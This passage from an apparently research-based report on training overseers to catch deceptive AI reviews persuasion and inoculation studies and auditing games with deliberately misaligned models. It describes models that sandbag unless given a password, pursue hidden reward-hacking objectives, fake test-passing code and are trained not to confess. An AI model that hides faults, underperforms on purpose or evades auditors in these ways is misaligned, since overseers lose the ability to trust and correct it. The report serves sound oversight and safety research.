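In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says that besides being reminded that AI can be wrong, people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail and to build the habit of pushing back. The team is developing a course for teachers on this basis.

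### Attention that follows the agent

Watching an agent work can narrow a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video websites. Each site contained one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Participants did eight tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, and could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent did.

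People avoided more of the manipulation when supervising than when working alone. They did better on ten of the patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper's count of 14 improvements includes the four ties, according to its table. With the ticked consent box, for instance, 80% avoided the trap when supervising and 33% when working alone. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

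But participants did not notice more manipulation when supervising. They reported no awareness of it in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They often avoided a trap by stopping the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Operator may also have helped them avoid traps. In the researchers' earlier tests, it paused to ask for confirmation on five of the patterns, including the ticked box.

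Several participants looked only at what the agent had selected. One said of the other products on the page, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which left them less attention for the page itself. Although the manipulation in this experiment came from the pages rather than the agent, a deceptive agent could exploit the habit of looking only at what it selects. An operator who checked only the files it opened might never see the one with the fault.

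### Arguing with an AI

An operator who asks an agent to explain a suspicious change gives it a chance to argue its case, and current models argue very persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants had a text conversation about a British policy issue with either an AI or a human, without knowing which. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement with the position they argued for by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

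The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

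This matters when choosing whether a human actor or an AI should play the persona, because an actor typing at human speed could not produce as much plausible detail as an operator might get from a real agent. The experiment also gives a reason for caution about how much practice helps. Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which was not statistically significant. They were learning to persuade, and learning to resist persuasion may be easier or harder.

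The AI's initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This fading matters little in an approval task, where the agent has to be convincing only until the operator clicks "approve". But an operator can test a claim about code, whereas participants in these conversations had no particular duty to look for falsehoods.

Persuasion is much weaker when the AI has to fit it into other conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it secretly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. Those effects are equivalent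 to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a specific payment.

Part of the reason is that 40% of people in the covert group never met the argument, but the estimated effect on those who did was only 0.068 standard deviations. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them than people with an ordinary chatbot did, by 0.13 standard deviations. For people who had an openly persuasive conversation, the difference from the ordinary chatbot was 1.55 standard deviations.

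The operator's position is closer to the open conversation, because the operator asks the agent directly about what it may be hiding. The covert experiment is more relevant to Davidson's worry that chatbots could gradually change what staff at AI companies believe. It is mildly reassuring, although the researchers deliberately gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade.

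Operators know they are talking to an AI, but that knowledge may offer little protection against its arguments. In a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*).

Another experiment tested manipulation more directly, but its statistics are not reliable enough to use. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people AI responses that appealed to authority, urgency or other pressures. They report an effect size (partial η²) of 0.41, but the value calculated from their test statistic is about 0.19. They also give the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and people's vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, and they don't report how often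 people complied.

### Knowledge, attention and motive

These failures have different causes, and practice with personas would not help equally with all of them.

Some people lacked the knowledge to judge the work. A freelancer with no legal training may not recognize the rule that makes GPT-4's answer wrong, and a beginner may not understand what the code does. Sessions with a deceptive agent won't teach law or programming, so employers would have to choose people who already know the subject or teach it separately. But designing a revealing test is a narrower skill, and people did better in the second round of the coding experiment, which suggests they might learn it from attempts and feedback.

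Other overseers probably had the knowledge but looked in the wrong place. They reran an example that already worked, or watched only the product that the agent had clicked. Practice seems most promising for this group, because the reveal after each session can show trainees exactly where they failed to look. Any habit they form may not last through weeks of sound work by the agent, especially if alertness fades as quickly as it seemed to in the coding experiment.

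Motivation is harder to train. One programmer said the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem worth more effort. Another AI user, interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues before the experiment, admitted to knowingly skipping checks and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. The teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for finishing the survey, however well they graded. People whose jobs depend on catching faults may try harder, but they may also have a queue of approvals and a manager who complains about delays. A vivid mistake in training might make them more careful for a while, but it won't reduce the number of approvals waiting for them.

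A trainer could find out which problem a trainee has by giving a hint after a miss. If the trainee approves the faulty refund code, the trainer can ask them to look again at partial refunds. A trainee who then finds the fault at once had probably been looking in the wrong place or not trying hard enough, whereas one who still can't see it needs to learn more about the code. If the trainee had noticed the fault and approved the work anyway, more practice at spotting faults wouldn't address the problem.

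Most of the faults in these experiments were errors, either planted by the researchers or made by a model that was not trying to mislead anyone. The AIs in the persuasion experiments tried to change people's minds, but they had no faulty work of their own to hide. A deceptive coding agent could put a fault where operators rarely test and prepare an explanation for it, which would probably make the fault harder to catch. The agent could also give itself away, for example by contradicting itself when questioned. The 39% success rate in the coding experiment is therefore a poor guide to how untrained people would do against a deceptive persona, and any trial of the training would need its own untrained comparison group.

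## Trials of teaching people to resist AI manipulation

Several research teams have taught members of the public to resist persuasive AI or misinformation and then tried to mislead them. The results are mildly encouraging but hard to apply to overseers. Most teams tested people straight after the lesson, and few checked whether it had also made them reject honest messages. Two other teams put warnings on the screen while the AI was talking, and these may work at least as well as a lesson.

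### Acting as a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people act as a chatbot to teach them how one learns. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, participants did tasks that mirror the main stages of training a language model. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers to questions, and then chose between two acceptable replies according to which would earn more reward. Some examples concerned persuasion, such as messages about losing weight that appealed to logic or to a speaker's credibility. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

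Each of the 274 participants then met one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second recommended hotels in New York and marked some as "Featured", and the third tried to get money from people by any means, without offering a cause. The agents succeeded with 59.4% of the people who had watched the video and 48.2% of those who had done the tutorial. After adjustment for people's backgrounds, the tutorial cut the odds that an agent succeeded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.96). The drop in the success rate itself was smaller, at 11 percentage points before adjustment, or about a fifth of the successes.

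The pooled figure also mixes one malicious agent with two that Fan and colleagues classed as ethical.

| Agent | Succeeded after the video | Succeeded after the tutorial | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 41 of 54 (76%) | 36 of 52 (69%) | 0.63 |
| Hotel recommendation | 27 of 45 (60%) | 21 of 47 (45%) | 0.52 |
| Malicious request for money | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 42 (26%) | 0.68 |

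None of the three effects is statistically significant alone, and the effect against the malicious agent is the smallest. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.24 to 1.9, so the tutorial could have helped a lot or made things worse. A trial would need roughly 850 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 32% to 26%.

The tutorial may have made people more inclined to refuse either request without making them better at telling the two apart. If refusing the malicious agent counts as a hit and refusing the charity as a false alarm, d′ (a measure of how well people distinguished the two) was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the tutorial. This comparison is rough, because each person met only one agent and refusing a charity isn't a mistake in the way that stopping sound code is.

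Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance, but they also see signs of better judgment. The tutorial group rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the video group did. Those in the tutorial group who paid the malicious agent gave it $43 on average, compared with $61 in the video group, while donors to the charity gave slightly more. But only 11 people in each group paid the malicious agent, and everyone knew the payments were simulated.

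It isn't clear why the tutorial had an effect. It raised how highly people rated their knowledge of AI, but those ratings did not predict whether an agent succeeded. It hardly changed how they rated their ability to notice and prevent AI influence. Perhaps an interactive tutorial just leaves people more alert than a video does. Among those who refused the malicious agent, 48% of the tutorial group mentioned something about the AI, such as its vague or repetitive answers, compared with 36% of the video group.

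The trial also shows why trainers should test their personas on people, because trainers who use only simulated overseers could badly misjudge how hard a persona is to resist. OpenAI, which devised the malicious scenario, had reported success rates of up to 57% when another AI played the target. The same kind of agent succeeded with only 32% of the people who had watched the video.

### Arguing with a chatbot

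A chatbot can also openly play the attacker and then help its target respond. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Forty, which first challenged a true belief about health or nature and then led the participant through refuting four common misconceptions. Of the trials described here, this one most resembles a persona session followed by a debriefing.

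Each of the 61 people in the analysis took four lessons on different topics. They prepared for one by talking to Forty, for another by reading an essay supporting the belief, and for a third by writing their own refutations. They had no preparation for the fourth. Every lesson ended with a persuasive essay that argued against the belief and misused citations. Participants rated their certainty on the same 15-point scale that McGuire used.

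During the attack, certainty fell by an average of 0.50 points after the chatbot, 1.62 after writing, 1.80 after reading and 2.18 with no preparation. The difference between the chatbot and no preparation was statistically significant when the two were compared directly, but a test across all four conditions found no significant difference (p = .09). In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's advantage over no preparation was only 0.32 points (p = .39), slightly less than the advantage of reading the essay.

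The averages are also hard to reconcile. With the chatbot, certainty rose by 0.24 points during the preparation and fell by 0.50 during the attack, which should leave a net loss of about 0.26 points. But the reported loss over the whole lesson is 1.35 points, compared with 0.54 for readers. The most likely explanation is that the researchers removed different outliers from each comparison. If so, the chatbot's advantage over reading depends partly on which participants' answers they excluded.

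A much larger experiment gave little reason to prefer conversation to a written article. For *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election. Some received AI-written rebuttals of rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, either as an article or in conversation with a chatbot. The others received AI-written material on neutral subjects. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours.

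Both formats reduced belief in the rumours, immediately and when the researchers contacted people again after the election. The articles did about as well as the chatbots, although only a tenth of participants were in the article groups, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. An employer who wants to teach operators some familiar tricks could reasonably begin with a handout. But both trials used written articles or essays as the test, and neither measured how well people question an agent that answers back, which is the skill a live persona seems best suited to teach.

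### Learning what to ask

Children at a Texas university's summer camp learned to question an AI. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had middle-school pupils play a game in which small teams chatted anonymously with one another and with an equal number of AI doubles imitating them. After each 100-second round, every pupil voted for a player they thought was an AI. The doubles were more convincing on the second day because the pupils had filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, but the share of correct votes still rose from 79.3% to 86.7%.

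That rise was not statistically significant (p = .10), though the difference between the days was significant in a model of 215 votes that accounted for the round and the number of remaining players. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the game. To check whether the second day was easier, the researchers judged the transcripts themselves and scored about 92% for both days.

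The human players served as the harmless cases. Each pupil had to name one suspect, so nobody could score better by distrusting everyone, which is useful in a training exercise. But the scores are less impressive than they look. With three pupils and three doubles, a random vote for another player would be right 60% of the time in the first round, and pupils could easily recognize their own double. The pupils also coordinated their votes more on the second day, so one observant child could have raised the whole team's score.

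More interestingly, the share of pupils' messages that drew on information the AI didn't have rose from 3.0% on the first day to 15.4% on the second. One pupil asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" The same pupil asked how many people were in the chat and found that the AI would answer six, though only three of the players were human. Such questions can expose an AI even if it copies a child's slang well. They resemble the successful tests in the coding experiment, which targeted a particular weakness instead of judging how good the work looked. The payments operator could do something equivalent by putting a partial refund through by hand before listening to the agent's explanation.

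### How quickly the effect fades

Persona training is too new for anyone to know how long its effects would last, but inoculation against misinformation offers a rough guide. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculated people judged misinformation less credible by a modest 0.36 standard deviations but were not significantly less willing to share it.

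In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans, following people for about a month after a single lesson. The lesson was a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the *Bad News* game, or a video about emotionally manipulative language. The animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics summarizes the experiments in *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*.

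The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. By 30 days, the text's effect had weakened and was inconclusive, while the video's was still clear. All three effects faded fastest in the first few days. The game experiment had fewer participants than planned because so many dropped out, which may partly explain its poor result. In one of the experiments, 60% of participants had dropped out by day 30.

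Some participants received a booster after about ten days. In the final video experiment, a booster that reviewed how to spot manipulation, without repeating the warning about it, preserved all of the original effect at 30 days. Boosters that repeated the original video or only the warning each preserved roughly 86%. In the text and game experiments, boosters had no statistically significant benefit.

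People who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better later, and memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did. These results favour reminding trainees of the lesson over frightening them again every few months, an approach that might follow from McGuire's suspicion that the urge to defend a belief fades with time. About ten days after a persona session, a trainer could send operators a short review of the tricks they met and the checks that exposed them.

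*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most durable result, from a trial on Instagram. British users aged 18 to 34 saw a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation. When polled one to ten days later, 59.6% of respondents from this group correctly identified the manipulation in an invented headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later the gap was still 22 points, although the later respondents were probably different people.

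That is a remarkable result for a 19-second advertisement, and it may be overstated. Only about 1% of the people polled answered, and the treated group included only people who had watched at least half of the advertisement. Instagram's advertising system also prevented proper random assignment. The poll had one question with two possible answers, and the headline was manipulative, so someone who had merely become more inclined to answer "manipulation" would have done as well as someone who had learned to recognize it.

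### Better judgment or more suspicion

The same doubt applies to many inoculation studies. As the first section described, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that two popular games only made players more suspicious, while the larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues found better discrimination and no general rise in scepticism.

The meta-analysis of 42 studies supports the more favourable view. Inoculated people judged true information 0.20 standard deviations more credible, whereas a general rise in suspicion should have made them trust it less. Some of that gain may come from lessons that teach facts as well as tricks, such as the text on climate change. A course could similarly show operators plenty of sound code.

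Both sides may be right, because the average effect of many kinds of lesson can be positive even if particular games don't work. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether the games improve people's judgment or risk making them doubt all news. In *Bad News*, players practise creating and spreading misinformation, which probably gives them little practice at recognizing an honest report.

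Teaching people to recognize a trick may not make them better at judging what is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped participants identify the technique, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers added a prompt to think about accuracy. A dishonest agent can be calm while an honest one sounds pushy about a deadline, so the debriefing should cover both how the agent applied pressure and how the operator could have found out whether the code worked.

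### Warnings during the conversation

Live warnings don't require people to remember anything. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared two kinds of live warning with two kinds of briefing. In both kinds of warning, an animated dog barked while a message named the suspected tactic and invited the user to think again. Some users could dismiss the message, while others had to type a reply before continuing. Half of the people briefed beforehand also had to write a manipulative message.

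| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a significant difference to acceptance, but the group that received it did not differ significantly from the briefed groups, so the study does not show that warnings work better than training. The briefings lowered acceptance by about 12 points, and the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 15 points or more. A larger study might well have found that the briefings worked.

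The researchers expected the compulsory reply to protect people most, but it had no detectable benefit. The writing exercise also had no visible benefit beyond that of the briefing. Employers should be wary of assuming that a more demanding exercise will protect people better, or that making operators type a justification will improve their approvals.

The warnings worked even though the detector made mistakes. For each person in the group that could dismiss warnings, it missed about one of the ten planned manipulations and flagged about four messages that were meant to be harmless. Roughly a third of the warnings were false alarms, assuming the researchers' script correctly identifies which messages were manipulative. The acceptance rate covers only steered suggestions, so it can't show whether the false alarms made people less likely to accept good advice.

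*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings on a larger group. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim, such as steering someone towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open these replies to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

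People moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. The difference was half a standard deviation, which is large for such a light intervention. However, every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. People might have resisted honest advice just as firmly if the same notice and labels had appeared beside it.

The labels also came from the chatbot itself, which had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. In real use, a detector would have to work from the text alone, and the researchers' attempt to build one failed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with two human judges ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. The judges agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). Marking trainees on whether they name the "right" tactic would be unfair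 if informed researchers can't agree on it.

Although these labels are unrealistic at work, they are practical in training because the trainer controls the persona. The trainer can have it record its intended tactic before each message, then show the trainee those records in the debriefing. The trainee could then see where the pressure began and which of their questions the persona had dodged. The persona may not always follow its written plan, so the trainer would need to check the records against the messages first.

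Neither experiment removed the warnings to test what people had learned from them. An operator who relies on the warnings may do worse when the detector fails, or may stop reading them after a few weeks of false alarms. Warnings about language would also be little use against a coding agent that hides a fault and describes its work in a neutral tone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest combining preparation with light warnings, which seems sensible, but they did not test this.

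### Whether noticing leads to resistance

In these experiments, people who noticed manipulation did not reliably resist it. Participants in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues flagged an AI's claims to human feelings or memories 14.0% of the time, more often than any other tactic, but accepted 73.3% of the suggestions that came with those claims. They flagged flattery only 4.0% of the time and accepted 77.0% of the suggestions that came with it. People who scored higher on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more messages but were no less likely to go along with the AI.

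The warnings tested by Smith and colleagues changed both what people thought of the chatbot and what they came to believe. They lowered ratings of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but people's intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Users in the warning group offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, though that count includes messages sent before the first warning appeared. They disputed the chatbot's claims in 28.4% of messages and challenged its motives in 4.6%.

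The more often users went along with the chatbot, the further they moved towards its position (r = .28). Those who disputed its claims more often tended to move slightly less (r = −.13), while challenging its motives had no clear relation to the direction of the shift. These are only correlations, and people who were never going to agree may have argued more. Still, trainers could have operators practise demanding evidence from an agent they suspect and testing its claims, which would be useful whether or not the suspicion was right.

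The table lists the individual trials but omits the pooled analyses and the month-long series on boosters, which combined several kinds of lesson and test.

| Trial | Who took part | Lesson or help | Test and timing | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 274 American adults | Acting as a language model | Talk with a persuasive AI, same session | Charity appeal and hotel recommendation, each with different people |
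| Szabó and colleagues | 61 English-speaking adults | Refuting misconceptions with a chatbot | Misleading essay, immediately | None |
| Linegar and colleagues | 5,432 American voters | AI-written rebuttals of rumours | Rumour articles, immediately; beliefs again after the election | None among the test articles |
| Schumacher and colleagues | Middle-school pupils | Repeated games against AI impostors | Votes during play, over two days | Human players |
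| van der Linden and colleagues | 806 poll responses from British Instagram users | 19-second video | One headline, after 1–10 days; new poll at five months | None |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 150 American adults | Briefings or live warnings | Steered suggestions, same session | Neutral messages, not counted in the acceptance rate |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 American adults | Live warnings with explanations | Change in belief, same session | None |

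## Exercises with deliberately misaligned models

The chatbots in those trials tried to change people's minds, but they had no faulty work to conceal. AI safety researchers have built models that do conceal a fault and challenged skilled colleagues to find it. These exercises show how to make a misaligned persona and how hard it can be to catch. They show much less about training, because the researchers were testing detection methods and did not check whether anyone improved with practice.

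### Instructing a model to misbehave

The easiest way to make a persona is to write instructions for an ordinary model. Most chatbots and agents receive a system prompt, which sets out their role before the conversation starts and which users normally don't see. A trainer can use this prompt to tell the model to plant a fault and hide it, and can rewrite the prompt between sessions.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses two kinds of prompt. An explicit prompt describes the misaligned action, the tool to use and the situation in which to act. A "values-only" prompt describes the agent's identity, beliefs, desires and behavior, but never tells it to pursue a misaligned goal. A separate model checks that the values-only prompt contains no such instruction. For the refund session, an explicit prompt might tell the agent to leave partial refunds out of the calculation and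 blame a new currency format. A values-only prompt might describe an agent that takes pride in closing tickets quickly and thinks reviewers waste its time.

If the prompt specifies the misconduct, the trainer knows where the fault should be. An agent given only misaligned values must come up with its own misconduct, which may look more natural, but the agent may also work honestly for the whole exercise. The trainer would have to inspect the code before each reveal to find out whether the agent had misbehaved.

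Models instructed to act misaligned do so very consistently when the questions are easy. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions and told it to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. It picked the misaligned answer 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% when told to be helpful, harmless and honest. The misaligned answers were meant to be obvious, and the model only had to point to them, which is much easier than keeping a false story consistent while an operator asks about the rounding rule.

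An instructed model may also refuse the role or give itself away. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, used a "helpful-only" version of Claude to play its misbehaving characters. The term usually means a model without the normal training to refuse harmful requests, and most employers can't get one. Even this version sometimes confessed when another model interrogated it, so a further model scored each reply for signs of a confession and rewrote any that revealed too much. A trainer could run a similar filter during a live session, as long as it didn't also protect the persona from questions that ought to expose it.

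### Training a fault into a model

The alternative to prompting is to train the bad trait into the model. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Training takes more work than writing a prompt, but it leaves no instructions that would reveal the trait if a red-teamer found them.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the bad behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones so that the model would otherwise behave normally. The other used 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Small datasets can be enough for simpler traits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model only on conversations in which it confirms a user's correct answer, then testing whether it also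 confirms wrong ones.

Models trained on documents also often admitted their hidden behaviour to an interrogator, while most of those trained on conversations did so less reliably. A second round of training, on conversations from which the researchers had removed the confessions, made both kinds much less likely to confess. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), such training cut confessions to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already knew about the hidden behaviour. The model had attributed its odd habits to flaws in its training, but after the second round it described them as just a helpful way of presenting information.

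Inconsistent behavior can be a bigger problem. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on medical, financial and sports material with questions outside those subjects, and they gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. The models with a Hitler persona in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) identified themselves as Hitler only 31% of the time when they had no system prompt, and their rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3% to 19% depending on the prompt. A trainer therefore has to label each case by what the model did in that case. An operator who approves sound refund code is right to do so, even if a misaligned model wrote it.

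Training can also damage a model's other behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace consider this a neglected problem in *How to train your model organism* (2026). They examined 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, the models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation but only 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. One gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. They also compared two models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that both showed the trained behaviour about 71% of the time, but one of them kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

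A trainee would soon learn to recognize a persona that repeats itself. Their d′ would rise during the course and fall back at work. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of only on examples to copy, then blending the result with the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained)

W stands for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The blend is the original model when q is 0 and the fully trained model when q is 1. Lower values of q make the model more natural but weaken the bad behaviour, so a trainer would have to try several values.

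They also used a test that trainers could copy, in which a judge model sees samples of reasoning from the altered model and the original, then guesses which model wrote each new sample. If the judge is right only half the time, the altered model's reasoning has no obvious signs of the change. Overseers who inspect a model's internal activity would need a further check, because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this sort of training also leaves signs there.

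For most operators and moderators, a well-tested prompt is probably the better starting point. A trained model makes more sense for red-teamers, who may be able to read or change the prompt.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team hides a trait in a model and another tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described an influential one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025.

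Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human judgments. The researchers wanted a chatbot that secretly aimed to get high scores from reward models, even when it knew that users wouldn't like the result. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented these mistakes as facts, many of them citing a fictional Oxford study.

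Next, they rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. It also began exploiting the other five, and new ones that it read about in a news article during a conversation. This suggests that it had learned a general objective instead of 47 separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained it to keep the objective secret. One of the invented mistakes was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by these mistakes, and the training included questions designed to expose the objective.

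Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had about three days to look for concerning behaviour, explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause.

| Team | What it could use | How it found the objective | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data and the model's internals | Examined internal activity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
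| 2 | Training data and the model's internals | Catalogued odd behaviour, then examined internal activity | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and the model, but not the main tool for reading internal activity | Drew suspicious phrases out of the model and searched the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The times measure how long each team took to discover the documents about reward models, after which the rest was fairly easy. Team 1 was a single researcher in New York who found the answer before most of their Californian teammates were awake, so the organizers split the original team in two and let the others continue.

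Most operators and moderators have about as much access as Team 4, which spent over 70 hours and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Its members came from outside Anthropic, so differences between the people may explain part of the gap. They did notice some clues, such as the model rating its own sycophancy at an average of 8.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. But without the data they couldn't rule out simpler explanations, for example that someone had trained each odd habit directly. A persona this secretive would be a poor choice for a morning's course, since nearly every trainee would fail and few would learn why.

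The teams spent some of their time on accidental features of how the exercise was built. Two teams investigated why the model thought the year was 2025, which was a side effect of the invented documents. Team 3 searched the data for two people mentioned in a training example and found a document about a different man with the same name as one of them, because the AI that wrote the material kept reusing the name. The team was about to find the documents by a better route anyway. A course could easily have the same flaw if one AI writes all its cases. Trainees might learn to expect trouble whenever a certain invented customer appears.

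All four teams investigated the same misaligned model, so the game could not show how often they would have accused a harmless one.

### Five models, two of them underperforming

A game at the UK government's AI Security Institute did include harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on some tests than they could, and another team of similar size had to identify those two. These two models did better when their input contained a hidden password, which let the organizers prove that the models were holding back.

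The detecting team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, questioning the models and measuring their internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also retrain them. It reported how confident it was that each model was underperforming on purpose.

| Model | What it did | Confidence after the first phase | Confidence after the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
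| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look like a larger one | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team judged one model in five correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and named Cedar, which was misaligned, as the only one fit for release. A d′ calculated from these verdicts would be below zero, but five models are far too few to show that the team was worse than chance. After retraining, the team caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it misjudged Oak, which it had judged correctly before, and finished with two out of five.

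The other team had given the harmless models odd habits as decoys, and these caused much of the trouble by making innocent mistakes look sinister. Oak and Baobab both used double negatives, so that habit did not prove innocence either. A course needs harmless cases like these because an honest coding agent may apologize too much or explain a rounding rule badly, and trainees should learn that neither is evidence of sabotage.

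The scoring rule probably distorted the team's answers. To win, the team had to rate its suspicion of each underperforming model at 90% or more and of each harmless model at 50% or less. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its confidence for that reason, and two of its ratings were 49%, just under the 50% limit. Trainers who ask operators to rate their suspicion should avoid a rule that rewards them for reporting more or less suspicion than they have.

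The AI Security Institute links to a demonstration, built by its research partner FAR.AI, where anyone can try the task. It could give a new red-teamer an idea of how hard the task is, though it is not a tested course.

### A possible case library

*AuditBench* offers far more material, with 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways and concealed it in two ways. Several of the models would suit particular jobs. When one model can't solve a coding problem, it writes a fake solution that works only for the known tests, which is close to what an operator needs to catch. Another tries to make users emotionally attached to it, which is more relevant to a moderator. A third gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, so a red-teamer would have to discover which users get special treatment.

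An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the published audits, and no people took part. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool.

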